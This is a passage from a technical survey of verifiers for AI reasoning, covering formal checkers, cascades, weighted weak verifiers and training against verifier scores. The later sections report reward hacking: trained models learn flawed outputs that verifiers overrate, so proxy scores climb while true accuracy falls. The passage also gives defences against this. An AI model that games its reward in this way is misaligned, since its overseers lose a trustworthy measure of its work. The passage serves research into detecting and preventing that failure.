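Skill at checking mathematics can carry over to other tasks to some extent. GPRM was trained on mathematical solutions, but its largest version found the earliest faulty step in 54.0% of records of AI agents shopping, doing simulated household tasks and answering research questions. GPT-4.1 found it in 28.0% of the records with a simple prompt and in 45.0% with a method designed for debugging agents.

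### Putting formal checkers on the same scale

Formal checkers are hard to compare with other verifiers because they often return no verdict. Suppose a benchmark has 100 sound and 100 flawed chains. A formal checker proves every step of 40 sound chains and, because of a bad translation, every step of one flawed chain. It refutes a step in 30 other flawed chains and returns no verdict on the remaining 129 chains. Its score depends on how the benchmark counts those 129.

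| Treatment of chains with no result | Sound chains accepted | Flawed chains rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as rejected | 40% | 99% | 57 |
| Count them as accepted | 100% | 30% | 46 |
| Leave them out | 100% | 97% | 98 |

The score of 98 covers only 71 of the 200 chains, probably the easier ones, so on its own it would misleadingly look like the best in the field. A fair report would also give the share of chains that received a verdict and the other verifiers' accuracy on the same 71 chains.

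A system that uses Lean can be compared directly with other verifiers if it always gives an answer. Safe combines Lean results with a PRM, so it can be scored on a selection test like any other verifier. FaithSieve can be scored on finding the first error because a language model decides the cases that Lean can't. These scores measure the combined system, and removing only Lean would show how much it contributes.

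Agreement with human labels is also the wrong standard for some formal results. If Lean refutes a step that the annotators accepted, and the formal statement is faithful to the step, the label is wrong. A benchmark can more usefully measure how often a formal checker reaches a result and how often its translations are faithful.

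## Combining verifiers and training models against them

The probability that an accepted chain is correct depends on the share of correct chains among those checked. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 chains, wrongly accepting 10% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejecting 10% of the correct ones.

| Correct chains among the 1,000 | Correct chains it accepts | Flawed chains it accepts | Flawed share of what it accepts |
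|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |

Although the verifier is equally good in every row, a solution that passes is almost certainly correct when the model solves most of its problems, and no more likely to be right than wrong when the model solves one in ten.

Verifiers can still be useful on hard problems. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures a verifier's benefit as the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share that were correct to begin with. That gain is 8.8 percentage points when 900 chains are correct and 40 points when 100 are. The same verifier can therefore help more on hard problems, even though the solutions it accepts there are less likely to be correct.

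Real verifiers also get worse on harder problems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that difficulty mainly makes verifiers reject more correct answers and has no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they catch. If the verifier above accepted only 60% of correct chains on the hard set, 60% of its accepted chains would be flawed.

### Selecting among many solutions

A developer might hope to get around a low success rate by sampling more solutions. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how well this works. Let p be the chance that a sampled solution is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct solution, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The system samples N solutions independently and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. The chance of submitting a correct solution is

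S_N = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = tp and s = tp + f(1 − p).

The factor in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and more samples don't change it. The results for p = 0.1 and the verifier from the first table are as follows.

| Solutions sampled | At least one is correct | The system submits a correct one |
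|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 50% |

A system that submits the highest-scoring solution has a different upper limit on its accuracy, which depends on how often the solutions that the verifier scores highest are correct.

Real problem sets mix easy and hard problems, which makes extra samples less useful than the average success rate suggests. Iyengar notes that, on average, a small Llama model solves a MATH problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

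Further samples therefore go mostly to problems where the verifier's acceptance is the weakest evidence that a solution is correct. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and one in 200 wrong ones. If it accepts 10% of the solutions to a problem, about 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong, but if it accepts only 1%, about half are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirmed this pattern: when experts rechecked accepted solutions, a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already found that if submitting a wrong program is penalized, drawing more samples soon stops helping and can then do harm.

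Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small labelled pilot to decide how many solutions to sample, which models to sample them from, and how much checking to do. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule, including one adapted from Singhi and colleagues' exponents, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

### Cheap checks first

In a cascade, a cheap verifier decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a more expensive one, such as an expert. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out when to pass a case on. It starts by assuming that the cheap verifier's scores are calibrated, so that 70% of solutions scored 0.7 are correct.

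Suppose running a further check counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong decision of either kind as a loss of 10. At a score of 0.95, accepting has an expected loss of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is lower than the loss from checking. At 0.7, accepting has an expected loss of 3 and rejecting has one of 7, so checking is better. The best policy therefore rejects below 0.1, accepts above 0.9 and runs the check in between.

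A useful first-pass verifier must be calibrated and also give many scores near 0 or 1. If half of all solutions are correct, a verifier that gives every solution 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but every case still goes to the expert.

In practice, scores can't be relied on to be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The upper threshold rises when the more resource-intensive check finds a flawed solution that scored above it, and falls slightly when that check finds a flawed one that scored below it. The algorithm must also send a few randomly chosen confident cases to this check to find mistakes among them. Each of these cases counts for more in the updates because it represents many unchecked ones.

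The user chooses a target α for the share of flawed solutions that the system accepts without a costly check. With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual share after N flawed solutions is at most α + Δ, where

Δ = (1 + 2η/q) / (ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)) + ln(4/δ) / (3Nq).

Here η is the size of the threshold adjustments and q is the smallest probability of a random check. A matching bound holds for false rejections. The result assumes nothing about the questions, the model or the cheap verifier, but it does assume that the costly check is always right.

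The guarantee is weak for short runs. With η = 0.01, q = 0.1 and 95% confidence, Δ is 0.43 after 1,000 flawed solutions and 0.03 after 100,000. In the experiments, the error rates still settled near their targets. The next table shows results on small Sudoku puzzles, where the system checked each digit as the model proposed it.

| Method | Accuracy | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Costly check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
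| Cascade, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Cascade, 5% error targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Cascade, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap scores only | 33.6% | 0 |

The reduction in resource-intensive checks was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the lightweight scores were less decisive. The cascade reached 60% accuracy with 2 of these checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 when every solution received one.

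The targets are also averages over all cases, so the error rate can be much higher on one kind of problem. Because α is a share of the flawed solutions, the base rate still matters. If only a tenth of the solutions are correct, a system that meets 10% targets may accept as many flawed solutions as correct ones.

A cascade is most vulnerable to confident mistakes. A substitution check passes Chain B without signaling any uncertainty, so only a random check would send it to someone who might notice the missing x = 0. A more expensive judge may also miss the error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper judging model, even at high reasoning effort, and that combining the two in a cascade gained little.

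### Saving an expert's time

When correct solutions are rare and valuable, as in research mathematics, it may be best to let an expert read everything that the cheap verifier doesn't reject. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore cap the share of valid solutions that the verifier may reject and, within that cap, try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. If a fraction p of the solutions are valid, the expert reads on average

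1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

solutions for each valid one found, where R is the share of invalid solutions that the verifier rejects and F is the share of valid ones.

OSVerify divides verification between a proposer and a validator. The proposer looks for errors in the whole solution, then in its halves, quarters and smaller parts. The validator judges each proposed error several times to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if the validator confirms at least one such error.

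Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with repeated votes by the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, on undergraduate competition problems. The last column below shows the result of their formula when one solution in 100 is valid.

| Verifier, rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions | Invalid solutions rejected | Solutions read per valid one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 |
| Repeated votes | 38.4% | 65 |
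| OSVerify | 70.4% | 32 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 12 |

Averaged over three test sets, OSVerify with GPT-OSS-120B left 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than voting did, and training the validator raised the reduction to 57%. The gains were smaller on research problems. The researchers chose the cut-off that kept false rejections within the 5% cap on the evaluated solutions, so it could reject more valid solutions in a new field. When they allowed no false rejections on the competition problems, untrained OSVerify with GPT-OSS-120B had no usable cut-off.

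### Weighting weak verifiers

Several imperfect verifiers can also judge the same solution together. A plain average gives a poor verifier as much say as a good one. Suppose verifier 1 accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, while verifiers 2 and 3 accept 60% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones. Verifier 1 accepts a solution and the others reject it. A majority vote rejects it too. But if half of all solutions are correct and the verifiers err independently, the odds that this one is correct are

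(0.9 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.5) × (0.4 / 0.5) = 2.88,

which is a probability of 74%.

Setting these weights requires knowing how accurate each verifier is. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a method that estimates this from how often each pair of verifiers agrees. If their errors are independent, two verifiers can agree more often than chance only because both respond to whether the solution is correct. Comparing many pairs gives an estimate of each verifier's accuracy. Weaver needs labels for only 1% of the questions, to estimate how many solutions are correct overall.

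A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 100 solutions to each question, and Weaver combined 33 reward models and LLM judges.

| Method | GPQA Diamond (science) | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| At least one of the 100 is right | 81.0% | 91.9% |

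The plain average used fewer verifiers, so not all of Weaver's lead over it comes from the weights. These test sets also grade only final answers, so the results don't show whether Weaver would reject Chain A. Running 33 verifiers takes a lot of computation, but a 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

### When verifiers share their errors

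Weaver assumes that verifiers make errors independently, so it can overestimate their accuracy when they share a bias. For example, if half of all solutions are correct, two copies of a verifier that accepts a random half are no better than chance, yet they always agree. If their errors were independent, they could always agree only if both were always right or both were always wrong. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra verifier helped less than the one before, and attributed this to biases that the verifiers share on hard examples.

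*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors are more correlated when the models share a developer or architecture, and also when each model is more accurate. More accurate models may therefore be less independent when used to check one another.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that checking helped most when the verifier came from a different model family, and least when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Self-checking may have helped less partly because some models had already checked their work while solving the problem, leaving fewer errors for a second check to find. Qwen3 models showed signs of checking themselves in 96% of their solutions.

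Adding LLM judges can even make their acceptance of an answer less reliable. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Suppose each judge accepts a correct answer 95% of the time, accepts a third of the wrong answers 70% of the time, and always rejects the other wrong answers. Going from one judge to a majority of three raises the share of correct answers accepted from 95% to 99%, a factor of 1.05. It raises the share of wrong answers accepted from 23% to 26%, a factor of 1.12. When the second factor is larger, a smaller share of accepted answers is correct. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH problems but not on the science questions in GPQA.

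### How a verifier can strengthen a weak generator

A verifier can also check each step as a model writes it, so that the model can retry any step the verifier rejects. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing each step correctly when all the earlier steps are correct. It completes a ten-step chain without error about 0.1% of the time. With a perfect verifier and up to ten attempts at each step, it succeeds 99% of the time.

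False acceptances quickly undo this, because a wrongly accepted step stays in the chain, while a wrongly rejected step only has to be generated again. With the verifier from the first table, each accepted step would be correct 90% of the time, and a ten-step chain would be correct only 35% of the time.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies how a verifier can learn to limit false acceptances (soundness mistakes) by allowing more false rejections (completeness mistakes). The learner starts with a finite set of candidate verifiers, one of which is always right. After it judges each chain, an expert reveals the first faulty step, and the learner discards the candidates that were wrong.

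If both kinds of mistake are equally acceptable, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so 1,024 candidates allow at most ten mistakes. A learner that must never accept a faulty step can accept a step only if all the remaining candidates accept it, so a mistake may eliminate only one candidate. The paper's general bound gives these limits for 1,024 candidates.

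| False acceptances allowed | Limit on mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| Any number | 10 |

Tolerating one false acceptance can therefore save a great many false rejections.

Balcan and colleagues then prove that such a learner can turn a weak generator into a reliable one. The combined system returns either a complete chain or "I don't know". Suppose the generator has at least some fixed chance of writing a correct next step on a fraction γ of the problems. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training, the system returns a flawed chain on at most a fraction ε_s of problems and gives up on at most

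(1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ,

where ε_s and ε_c shrink as training continues and depend on the limits for false acceptances and false rejections. If the learner never accepts a faulty step, ε_s is zero.

The theorem assumes that one of the candidates is a perfect verifier, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. It also assumes that a correct next step is always available, so the expert has to reject valid steps that cannot lead to a solution, such as 4 + 5 = 9 in the Game of 24.

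The verifier must also learn from the chains that its own decisions produce. When it wrongly rejects a step, the generator may write something it would otherwise never write. Records of a perfect verifier contain no such cases, because it never rejects a correct step. Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier trained only on such records can make many more false acceptances than one trained on its own interactions.

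### Training on a verifier's scores

Training a generator on a verifier's scores changes it much more than having it try again. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring chains more common, including flawed chains that the verifier scores too highly. The average score can then keep rising while the share of correct chains stalls or falls. A false acceptance rate measured before training no longer applies, because the model now writes different chains.

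This is hard to measure because the true score of each chain is usually unknown. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026) built a task where a program can compute the true score. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, and the program works out exactly which facts the decision depends on. The model trains on a flawed verifier's score while the program records the true one. The true score was 0.731 at the start of training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

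| Verifier that supplied the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The exact program | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| An LLM judge | 0.865 |
| A verifier that randomly misreads 5% of the facts | 0.821 |
| A verifier that randomly misreads 15% of the facts | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| A verifier that checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| A verifier that overrates some flawed explanations | 0.667 and 0.639 |

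In the run that ended at 0.667, the verifier's own score reached 0.940, so the run would have looked successful to anyone who watched only that score. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave nearly every explanation full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models, the overrating verifier led to a lower true score than exact rewards in all ten runs. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, much smaller than the original 0.218, and they could not explain the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

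### Defences

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a verifier before training a model against it. Their test measures how often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations whose true scores are known, and whether its scores are too high or too low on average. At the same rate of wrong preferences, verifiers that scored too high did about twice as much damage as those that scored too low, so a strict verifier is safer. The LLM judge had done well on this test, but this is only one judge in one run.

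Another defence is to keep checking whether some outputs are actually correct during training. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained only on a reward model's scores raised its score to 0.959 while its true accuracy fell from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318. Adding true checks on 5% of the responses prevented the collapse. This method used about as many true checks, including the labels used to train the reward model, as training only on true checks of 20% of responses, and the model learned faster.

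The evidence conflicts on which verifiers best resist exploitation in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that learned verifiers of mathematical answers were more accurate than rules in ordinary tests but easier to exploit in training. It recommends rules where they work well, and otherwise prefers models that only output a score to models that write a critique. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe exploitation with judges that don't reason before scoring, and none by its measure with judges that do. That study, however, covered questions without a checkable answer rather than mathematics, and it used another language model to measure true quality.

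The labels used to train a process reward model (PRM) may affect how easily models exploit it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared a PRM trained on human step labels with one trained without them. Models eventually exploited both, but took much longer to exploit the unsupervised one. Training a new PRM on the unsupervised PRM's labels instead of the human ones eliminated the crudest exploitation.

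*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates many wrong rewards from a flawed verifier, and Arunkumar and colleagues' result with 5% random misreadings also suggests this. Random errors don't consistently favour one kind of flawed chain, so they give the model less to exploit.

### Why the final score needs a different judge

If the judge that supplied the training reward also grades the finished model, wrong answers that it accepts count as progress. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, which is 58% of all answers. After training, the judge accepts 90% of all answers. That could mean the model is now always right, or that it is still right 60% of the time but has learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts as often as right ones.

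More data from the same verifier can't show whether training is making responses more correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applied three different rules for which responses were really correct to a single training record. All three rules were consistent with the verifier's output, but correctness rose under two of them and eventually fell under the third.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescores the trained model's responses with three judges from different developers and relies on their unanimous verdicts. The rubric stays the same, so any gap between the training score and the new score comes from the judges. A second judge can also confirm that a gain is real. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a judge from a different model family than the one used for the reward measured a larger improvement than the same-family judge,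 0.129 against 0.069 on the same 12 tasks. Where the two disagreed on individual citations, the same-family judge was more lenient.

A judge's preference for models from its own family sometimes has little effect. *CoEval* (2026), which ranks models with a mixed panel of judges, found that removing judges from the same vendor as the model under test changed no score by more than 0.016 and left the rankings unchanged. But judges from different vendors can still make the same errors, and a model that has learned to exploit one judge may also be able to exploit others. Where possible, people or an exact program should check a sample of the final outputs.
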